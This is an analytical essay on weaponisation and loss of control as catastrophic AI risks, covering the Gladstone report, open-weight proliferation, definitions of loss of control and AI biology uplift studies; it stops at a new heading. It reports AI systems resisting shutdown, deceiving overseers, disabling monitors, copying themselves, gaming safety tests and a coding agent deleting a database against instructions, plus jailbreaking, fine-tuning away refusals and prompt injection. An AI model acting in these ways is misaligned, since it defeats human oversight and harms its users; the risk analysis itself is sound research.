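# Weaponisation and loss of control as catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and how proliferation affects them

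## Where the claim comes from and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Analysts commonly divide it into weaponisation and loss of control. Weaponisation is the deliberate use of an AI system to design, build or carry out an attack that causes mass harm. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Proliferation is the growth in the number of people and organisations that can use, modify or build highly capable models. A further claim is that proliferation makes both an attack and a loss of control more likely.

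Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argue in *Defense in Depth* that rapidly expanding AI capabilities are increasing the risks that weaponisation and loss of control pose to national security. They write that "the ongoing proliferation of these capabilities serves to amplify both risks", and that the US government therefore has to intervene. Their action plan is dated 26 February 2024 and came out on 11 March.

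### The Gladstone report

The three authors wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave US officials technical briefings on AI. Their client was the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the bureau asked for bids on a study that could help it decide whether to cover AI too. The contract was worth $250,000. The client probably explains some of the report's vocabulary, such as its use of "breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train a state-of-the-art model from scratch, to measure safety margins.

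The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had also sought out sceptics and asked government weapons experts to look for flaws in its analysis. Such interviews are a reasonable way to learn what insiders worry about, but a much weaker way to learn how likely those worries are to come true, as Gladstone's own attempt at numbers shows. The team asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Egan noted in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone called the estimates informal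 and probably biased. Harris later said that only "5-10" people had been asked, as Krietzberg reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. The question was also loosely worded. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result might count as global and irreversible.

A disclaimer on the first page states that the views are the authors' alone, and a State Department official repeated this to Egan. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" and that people in the AI field disagree about how urgent the risk is.

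The report commissioned by the Biden administration describes weaponisation broadly, including biological, chemical and cyber attacks, drone swarms, mass disinformation and psychological manipulation, with AI systems helping to design an attack or carrying it out. In one passage that Egan quotes, an operator types a one-line order to crash the North American power grid, and the system's response is good enough to do it. No system of early 2024 could manage that, but the report states that AI systems "can and will be weaponized in many ways", a line quoted in WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*.

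They hedge more on loss of control. Here they are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. The mechanism is misalignment, in which a model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. VentureBeat and Egan quote the main steps of the reasoning. A misaligned AGI would be very good at finding strategies for whatever goal it had. Most effective strategies for most goals involve gaining power, which includes staying switched on, because a system cannot reach its goal once it is turned off. A misaligned AGI might therefore block its own shutdown, deceive people and take control of its surroundings.

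The authors concede that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. Krietzberg reports that they rely instead on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Mowshowitz, who shares most of their worry, thought they had missed a way that control could be lost without any technical failure, because people may hand it to AI systems on purpose or under competitive pressure. Apollo Research noted on its *Global Policy* page in November 2025 that policymakers still had no uniform definition of loss of control.

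Gladstone proposed that a new federal agency license the training and deployment of powerful models, and that Congress outlaw training runs above some level of computing power. Officials would also consider making it a crime, possibly with jail time, to publish the weights of powerful models. Abroad, the US would work towards a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint controls on the AI supply chain. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the training ban was "extremely unlikely" to become policy, and he wondered whether a ban on open release would just send developers to Europe. Mowshowitz liked the structure but objected to the example thresholds, which on his reading would have put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, in the banned tier. Gladstone replied under his post that the figures were only illustrations.

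Other critics focused on the authors' associations. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an opinion piece, tied the plan to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI-caused extinction is common. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* emphasised that Beall, who had left Gladstone, launched a political fundraising committee for AI safety on the day the report appeared. Jeremie Harris answered that the committee was independent and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding. These associations have little bearing on whether the argument is right. The data scientist David Bader addressed the substance, telling Krietzberg that he saw "a lot of hype", some real threats and a number of sensible policies. The Biden administration did not take the advice on weights. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the administration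 saw no need to restrict open models for the time being.

### Four claims in one sentence

Gladstone's sentence packs together four claims, and any of them could turn out false while others hold:

1. People can use AI systems as weapons at catastrophic scale.
2. People can lose control of AI systems.
3. Wider access to capable models makes catastrophic weaponisation more likely.
4. Wider access to capable models makes loss of control more likely.

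Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Suppose researchers show that a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, gives real help to someone planning an attack. That is evidence about whether catastrophic weaponisation is possible. Whether wider access raises the risk also depends on factors such as how many people want to carry out such an attack, how much the model adds to what they could already do, and whether defenders with the same model gain more than attackers.

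Likewise, loss of control can be possible without wider access making it more likely. If only the very largest systems could escape human control, and a handful of companies held all of them, giving the public weaker models might add almost nothing to the danger. William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI company Lightning AI, went further and wrote that closed-source AI was the more likely cause of an extinction-level event. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and VentureBeat quotes no argument from him, but he could be right.

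Wider access would also affect the two risks differently. It could increase the risk of weaponisation by putting a capable model within reach of somebody malicious. It could increase the risk of loss of control even without malice, because more users means more occasions for somebody to be careless, remove a precaution, or run a system that nobody is watching. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that signs of an incident are harder to detect with open models, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

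Harris and colleagues suggest that proliferation could also raise the risk through rivalry. As the means of building advanced AI spread, countries may race to acquire their own systems, which makes accidents on the scale of weapons of mass destruction more likely. This is plausible, but it combines the effects of competition and proliferation. According to TIME, Harris and colleagues blame "race dynamics" between labs for worsening both hazards, and three closed companies can race each other without any proliferation. Evidence that competition erodes safety therefore does not yet show that wider access erodes it too.

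### Weights, safeguards and agents

How much access matters depends on the kind of access people get, which mostly depends on who holds the weights. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers using an enormous quantity of examples, and it is very expensive. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost.

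An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that had released such models by July 2024, though not always their most advanced ones. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface and never receive the weights.

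| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Customers whom the developer accepts | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can alter it | The developer, and customers within limits it sets | Anyone with the file |
| Who can monitor its use | The developer or host | Only whoever runs that copy |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer | Nobody, once copies are out |

Events in June 2026 illustrate the bottom row. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and their developer, Anthropic, suspended access. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 13 June the Chinese company Zhipu released an open-weight model, GLM 5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a defence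 of open models, puts its performance within one percentage point of the leading American systems at roughly a fifth of the cost. No government order could have withdrawn GLM 5.2 once it was out. Edouard Harris had made the same point to VentureBeat two years earlier, saying that if someone fine-tunes an open model for weaponisation, "you can't take it back — you just take the damage".

A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals its weights. Gladstone's team told The Washington Times about lab employees working from laptops in a nearby Starbucks. However, Mowshowitz observed in his review that nobody had yet reported a successful theft of a major lab's weights, which he found odd if security was as poor as Gladstone's sources said.

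Safeguards are the measures developers take against harmful use. Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it refuses dangerous requests, while input and output filters, monitoring and account bans operate on the computers that host the model. None of these necessarily removes the underlying ability. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it largely to organisations that pass a verification check. Safeguards can also block legitimate requests, and Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 as producing about 55% fewer of these blocks than the previous version.

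A downloaded model runs without the host's safeguards. Its refusal training is still in the file, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can get past it by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the refusal does not trigger. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond. Gladstone recommended controls on publishing weights because users can strip safeguards from open models easily and at low cost. It seems to have done so somewhat reluctantly. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had looked hard for alternatives.

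An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot stops after producing an answer, but in an agent, surrounding software runs the model's output as a command, feeds the result back in as new input, and repeats until the task is done or someone intervenes. An attacker can therefore use an agent to carry out work as well as to get advice. Agents also raise worries about control because a person no longer has to approve each step before it takes effect. The Gladstone report includes an anecdote about a major lab that tested newly enhanced agents with no monitoring and no controls. Mowshowitz conceded that the risk at the time was probably minimal, but thought the test set a very bad precedent.

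### What models can do in late 2026

Gladstone did its interviews when GPT-4 was close to the best system available, and the best systems have improved a lot since then. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within about ten days of each other, all of them closed. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, 69.9% on the software engineering test FrontierSWE v2, and, when it can use tools, 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. TecAdmin warns that these are the company's own figures. People are also using such models more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests per business user to its large reasoning models, which customers typically use for harder and longer work, rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Open-weight models trail the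 closed ones, but *Beyond the Binary* describes the gap as closing rapidly. The November flagships presumably all took more computing power to train than the example ceiling in Gladstone's plan, so a cap at that level would have prohibited them unless the new agency had since raised it.

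## What counts as weaponisation, what counts as loss of control, and how to tell them apart

In the executive summary of their plan, Harris and colleagues define loss of control in a footnote and do not define weaponisation. The footnote describes a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", and attributes the escape to a failure to align AGI. This definition is narrow because it excludes a system that kills a million people before anyone contains it.

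Other definitions are much looser, and the differences have started to matter in law because companies need to know what counts as loss of control before they can report it. According to *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) treats it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and mitigate.

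### Rival ways of sorting the risks

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers by what causes them:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm.
- An AI race is competition that pushes companies or states into deploying unsafe systems.
- Organisational risks are accidents inside the bodies that build and run AI, such as a leaked model.
- Rogue AIs are systems that pursue unintended goals and slip away from their operators.

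Their broad malicious-use category includes engineered pandemics and disinformation, but also a government using AI surveillance to entrench itself and a person knowingly releasing an agent that nobody can control.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify AI risks as malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. This is a slightly odd place for it, because an AI system could also undermine human control while working as intended. They acknowledge in the same chapter that someone could design or instruct a system to do this, out of malice or from a belief that people ought to have less control over AI.

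*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four systemic risks named in the EU Code as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Three of these are kinds of attack or influence, while loss of control is a change in the relationship between people and a system. One event could therefore be both loss of control and cyber offence, for example if a system that nobody could shut down began breaking into hospital networks.

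The AI companies mostly start from capabilities. Chin finds that their safety frameworks generally include tests of what a model can do, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as matters of consensus. Harris and colleagues say the labs also take the possibility of losing control seriously, citing an OpenAI post and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both from 2023. Testing for capabilities makes sense for a developer that has to assess a model before knowing who will use it. But the ability to write malware is the same whether a criminal asks for the malware or a misaligned model produces it unasked, so a capability test alone cannot separate weaponisation from loss of control.

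These schemes differ most in how they classify military use. Hendrycks and colleagues put autonomous weapons and cyberwar under the AI race, because they argue that rivalry drives militaries to adopt systems whose collective effect none of them wants. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives war between great powers its own category, alongside loss of control, misuse and authoritarian lock-in. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Bengio and colleagues have no chapter on military use. The Gladstone report clearly includes states under weaponisation, since its concerns include drone swarms and foreign governments stealing American models.

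Counting attacks by states as weaponisation seems right. If an AI-designed pathogen kills a city's population, the harm to the victims is the same whether an army or a cult released it, and it would be strange to call only the cult's attack weaponisation. It is still useful to treat states separately, because refusals and account bans don't constrain a government that trains its own model.

Misuse can also be a broader term than weaponisation. Barnett and Scher use it to include harm that "incautious" actors cause by accident. If weaponisation is defined as deliberate use, it does not cover a biologist who starts an outbreak by carelessly following a model's bad advice.

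Chin surveys many more schemes and calls the way authors choose and group the risks "fairly subjective". One scheme sorts risks by accountability and separates criminal from state weaponisation. Another divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anybody intended the harm and whether it came from a system's competence or its failure. This avoids forcing each case into a single category, but policymakers still have to decide which combinations deserve a response.

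### How large and how lasting

Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risk as extending up to human extinction but set no lower limit. Chin gives "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, even if it involves no mass death.

Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, tried to measure scale for loss of control in particular. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could reasonably meet at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of the 40 had enough detail for the team to estimate an economic cost. The costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The team then proposed three degrees:

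- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is an old US government threshold for a national-level cyber attack on data, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

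The middle category runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of nearly 400,000, so it covers anything from a bad regional blackout to a disaster just short of the end of humanity. The accompanying graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. A scenario's place on one axis therefore fixes its place on the other, and the graph cannot represent a harm that is terrible but brief, or mild but permanent. They concede that cost may not be the perfect proxy. Their review is more useful as evidence of how rarely anyone describes loss of control concretely.

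Definitions of loss of control differ more on whether the loss must be permanent than on its scale. The EU Code describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying how long the loss must last. Stix and colleagues point out that, by this wording, loss of control may already have happened. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, so its user had arguably lost the ability to direct it reliably. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is at least as broad. Its definition includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, could cover many ordinary software faults.

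The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted a case as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a case counts if recovery is possible, but only at ruinous cost. In the 2026 edition, which Stix helped write, Bengio and colleagues settle this by describing regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible". The Gladstone footnote is still the strictest of these definitions.

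Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition of loss of control may lead people to "cry wolf" over faults that an engineer can fix quickly. Under the strictest definition, nobody could identify a case until every attempt at recovery had failed. A reasonable compromise is to require both the loss of reliable control described in the Code and the lack of a clear way to regain it described in the 2025 report. The wiped database doesn't meet this definition because the agent was easy to stop, though the incident could still be a warning sign.

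### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. It might disable a monitor or copy itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to a system that does not resist oversight, because they trust it or because competitors have done the same. Over time, the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

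Research on loss of control mostly concerns the active kind. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter to it and discuss some similar passive scenarios under the heading of human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the subject further, to systems that seek power without anyone intending it, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

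That is a fair comparison of two isolated systems, but in practice passive loss might make active loss easier. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story in which a company deploys a system that has learned to pass its safety tests without acquiring the goals its makers wanted. The system is helpful at first, and people come to rely on it so heavily that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It begins to resist only after users have lost most of their practical ability to switch it off. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

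Military targeting shows how human oversight can become nominal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from active conflict in which officers approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Each officer could have refused, but lacked the time and information to know when to do so.

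Whether that already amounts to loss of control depends on how hard it would be to reverse. An army could regain oversight by ordering its officers to spend an hour on each target, but it would then act more slowly. If it came to believe that slowing down meant defeat, it might never give that order. Passive loss is therefore a matter of degree, unlike a system's escape from its operators. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and treats all human control as a matter of degree. It defines control as setting goals and achieving them, so one has to ask who has control and at what level, from a single person upwards. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it.

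Both active and passive loss of control can happen quickly or slowly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a decisive loss, which is quick and overt, from an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers a collapse. An active loss could be slow if a system evaded oversight in small steps over several years. A passive loss could emerge suddenly, as when a hospital discovers during a one-night outage that none of its staff can still do the work by hand.

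### Losing control without misaligned goals

Gladstone explains loss of control as a result of misalignment. Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, a method from safety engineering that does not rely on misalignment. STAMP treats a plant, an aircraft or an organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller issues commands, actuators carry them out on some process, and sensors report the result back to the controller. The system is safe as long as it stays within set limits, and an accident happens when the loops fail to keep it there.

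The associated technique for finding hazards, STPA, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or economic collapse, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what and what information comes back to the controllers. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen, considering the controller, actuators, process and sensors in turn.

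Suppose an AI system runs the cooling at a chemical plant and a temperature sensor reports ten minutes late. The system responds correctly to every reading it gets, but the plant still overheats. No component has a bad goal, and the AI is doing what it was trained to do. Barrett and colleagues call it a critical insight that hazards can arise this way. Their own worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

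Automated warfare would be a much larger case. In another story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a military system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates at once. The other side's systems retaliate in turn, as their owners intended, and the war is over before any human has worked out how it began. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The market recovered quickly, whereas deaths in a war would be irreversible.

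Stix and colleagues draw a similar line between misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if somebody solved the alignment problem. That seems right, but the engineering argument from Barrett and colleagues has limits. They use "loss of control" for any departure from safe limits, so most of what they describe would be brief and repairable. They analyse a simple loop with one controller, and they call it an open question whether the method works for AGI. They establish that losing control of a system does not require misaligned goals, but their method was not meant to show how often such failures could grow into catastrophes.

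### Two tests and six cases

The kind of harm does not reveal which category a case belongs to. Of the 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, two end in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, one in a large war and one in a cybersecurity incident. A list of weaponisation scenarios would contain much the same things. Two other questions separate them better:

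1. Whose intention does the harm serve? If some person or group wanted the mass harm, or wanted something and chose mass harm as the means, the case is weaponisation.
2. Could the people responsible for the system stop it? If whoever runs it can no longer halt or correct it, and has no clear way to regain that ability, the case is loss of control.

The answers are independent of each other, so a case can meet both tests or neither.

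| Case | Does the harm serve somebody's intention? | Can those running the system stop it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist plans an attack with a chatbot's help | Yes, the terrorist's | Yes | Weaponisation |
| A hostile state attacks with a stolen model | Yes, the state's | Yes, though the original developer cannot | Weaponisation |
| A user gives an agent a harmful goal and can no longer stop it | Yes, the user's | No | Both |
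| A misaligned system builds a weapon | No | No | Loss of control |
| A military system strikes the wrong target | No | Usually | Neither, in the simplest version |
| A ruler seizes power with obedient AI | Yes, the ruler's | Yes, but only the ruler's side can | Weaponisation if the seizure involves mass harm, otherwise neither |

The terrorist's case is simple if we distinguish the AI system from the attack, because the second test concerns only the AI system. The developer can close the account, even though a pathogen would keep spreading afterwards. If the test also covered the attack, every epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice would count as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues make the same distinction when they divide persistence into how hard it is to prevent further actions by the AI system and how hard it is to interrupt the harm already under way.

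The developer of the stolen model has lost control of it in an everyday sense. Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries use the term "loss of control" and found that in the defence sector it can even mean an adversary gaining control of a weapon. But Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if the system is "outside of anyone's control", and the hostile state controls its copy. If that state lost control of the model during an attack, the case would count as both weaponisation and loss of control.

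A crude version of the unstoppable agent has already existed. A month after GPT-4 came out, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, instructed to destroy humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. A competent successor would be a weapon that nobody could control, including the person who launched it. Hendrycks and colleagues classify such agents as malicious use, whereas Bengio and colleagues mention AI systems directed to undermine control in their chapter on loss of control. Anyone adding up estimates of the two risks should check for such cases, because they are easy to count twice. They are also easy to miss, since *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* deliberately excludes systems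 designed to resist oversight.

The misaligned system that builds a weapon is the reverse case. It involves a weapon but doesn't count as weaponisation, because no person chose to use the weapon. The table assumes that the operators can no longer intervene. If they notice in time and switch the system off, the incident is a near miss and belongs to neither category.

A strike on the wrong target is the hardest case to classify. It is an accident, because the commander meant to attack somebody but the resulting deaths served nobody's purpose, and the operators can normally ground the system after the first bad strike. It differs from the case of the misaligned weapon-builder in what Chin calls competency, since the military system failed at something people wanted, whereas the weapon-builder succeeded at something they did not want. But if the commander meant the campaign to kill on a mass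 scale anyway, the campaign is weaponisation and the misdirected strike is an accident within it. If officers approve targets without real review and can no longer do otherwise without unacceptable consequences, the case moves towards passive loss of control. If the strike sets off automatic retaliation that nobody can interrupt, it is outright loss of control.

The AI does exactly what the ruler tells it to do, so everyone else has lost control of their government to a person rather than to the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as a "top-down" kind of malicious use, and Barnett and Scher classify it as lock-in. It counts as weaponisation only if the ruler attacks people on a large scale. A bloodless seizure of power is therefore neither weaponisation nor loss of control, even though it might be as bad as some cases of either.

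Both tests can be hard to apply from outside. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them begins to act against its user. To the user, this could look just like misalignment. Bengio and colleagues treat such attacks as deliberate, and the harm does serve the attacker's intention, but an investigator might need the agent's full record to establish this. Recklessness is also hard to classify. A company that releases a system it knows to be dangerous does not want the resulting deaths, so it is not guilty of weaponisation under the first test, though many people would blame it nearly as much as if it were.

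### Why the distinction matters

The two hazards call for different precautions. To guard against malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend identity checks on customers, access only through cloud services where the provider can limit what people do, and tools that detect suspicious use. These measures screen, restrict or monitor users, so they would not correct a misaligned model even if they stopped all malicious use.

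Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. An identity check to catch malicious users would not have helped, because the fault lay in what the agent had learned. Finding such faults takes other kinds of work, such as examining a model's internal workings or testing it in conditions that differ from its training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that controlling AI systems needs a greater share of technical effort than the other three risks they discuss.

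An AI system that reliably did whatever its user wanted would have solved one version of the control problem, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist. How much alignment protects against misuse depends on whose intentions it refers to. Bengio and colleagues allow for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If society's intentions are the standard, a model that helps a terrorist counts as misaligned, and the distinction between the two hazards becomes less clear. If a developer trains a model to put the developer's limits above a user's wishes, better alignment helps against misuse, but only until someone with the weights trains those limits away.

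Barnett and Scher's ratings of four possible futures suggest that one risk could be low while the other is high. In one future, the US government runs a single national AI project and keeps its models from spreading. They rate the risk of misuse there as low and the risk of loss of control as high. If governments regulate lightly and models spread, they rate both as high. Only an international system for halting dangerous development gets a low rating on both, and that is the policy they favour, so their ratings are weak evidence about the size of either danger. Still, their ratings for the national project are coherent, because keeping a model away from terrorists does not make it obey the people who have it.

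Some measures would work against both risks. Good security for model weights keeps a capable model away from thieves and makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere. The international off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for rogue AIs could also shut down an attacker's system, provided that system ran on computers somebody knew about.

### What two categories leave out

Many writers think the list is too short, most often because it leaves out structural harms. These arise from the interactions of many people and organisations, without anyone intending them or any single system escaping. Examples include AI races and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy and government as institutions come to depend on AI systems. Bengio and colleagues give systemic risks their own heading. Chin treats geopolitical risk and gradual loss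 of control as catastrophic risks in their own right, and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in complex, tightly connected systems small failures can combine into disasters that nobody foresaw.

Races can reasonably be left off the list, because a race is a cause that might lead to weaponisation or loss of control, and listing it alongside them would count the same catastrophes twice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all four of their categories as causes, but when they explain how the categories connect, a race leads to one of the others. In one of their examples, competition makes a company spend less on information security, a model leaks, and somebody malicious gets hold of it. In another, competition and poor safety practice lead researchers to release a powerful system that they then lose control of.

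The corresponding reply for gradual disempowerment, that it is passive loss of control on the scale of a society, is less convincing because it relies on a broader definition than much of the research uses. Bengio and colleagues keep passive scenarios out of their chapter on loss of control, and Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. The second test, whether the people responsible could stop the system, is also hard to apply. In a heavily automated economy, each firm might be able to switch off its own AI systems but be unable to afford to, and no one would be responsible for the economy as a whole. The definition could be stretched to ask whether people collectively have any way to regain control without unacceptable losses. That is probably the right question, but there is no operator who could be asked to answer it.

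Some harms fit neither category, even when both are defined broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rapid changes in military AI could make states misjudge the balance of power and start wars they expect to win. Such a war could kill millions of people with conventional weapons even if every AI system involved stayed under control. The spread of capable models might make such wars more or less likely, and we could not tell which from evidence about weaponisation and loss of control.

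## Biological and chemical weapons: what the evidence shows

Most controlled experiments on whether AI models help people build weapons of mass destruction concern biology. Researchers try to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance on a task when they have an AI model, compared with having only other tools such as web search. The comparison with web search matters because so much biology is already public, and a model adds little danger by repeating textbook material that anyone can quickly find.

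### How researchers measure uplift

In a typical trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. The treatment group can use one or more models as well as the web, and the control group can use only the web. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their scores.

Studies can report the comparison between groups as a difference or a ratio. If 5% of the control group and 17% of the treatment group succeed, the difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 3.4. Some studies instead use an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Here it is about 3.9. Ratios can make a small change sound large. A model that raised the success rate from one in a thousand to four in a thousand would quadruple it, but 996 people in every thousand would still fail. The three extra successes could still matter a great deal if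 each caused an epidemic.

The choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. Answering questions tests whether someone can find and recognise correct information. Writing a plan tests whether they can combine many such answers and notice what is missing, but nobody carries the plan out, so the score is only a grader's opinion. Laboratory work tests whether they can carry out the procedure successfully. It also draws on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

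An attacker would have to do the physical work of making a weapon as well as the planning. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds tests for AI models, contrasts this with cyber attacks, where a model can act directly on digital systems. It expects dangerous biological capability to emerge by degrees, without one clear threshold. Laboratory trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker (its “uplift”), but *BioTIER* (2026) describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they cannot replace cheaper tests of the model alone.

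Those cheaper tests can be misleading. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether such a model could enable a novice to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

### Answering questions

The largest uplift so far has been on problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and working with only the web. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds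 and could program, and each typically did one task in one condition.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 figure makes more sense as one too, because accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large gain, although novices with a model were wrong more than four times out of five.

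On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using AI models beat experts who had only the web. On one virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may explain part of the gap. The best models usually scored higher alone than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could.

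On one of the eight tests, the models made no clear difference, and the control group scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the key scientific paper for that test, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, the models helped people find information more than interpret it. They also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards. I expect a real plot would trigger more filters than a test question, but this is still a poor result for the safeguards of mid-2025.

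Agents can now do some of this work themselves, rather than helping a novice do it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer-based tasks that combine biology with software, and every agent outscored the median human expert.

### Writing plans

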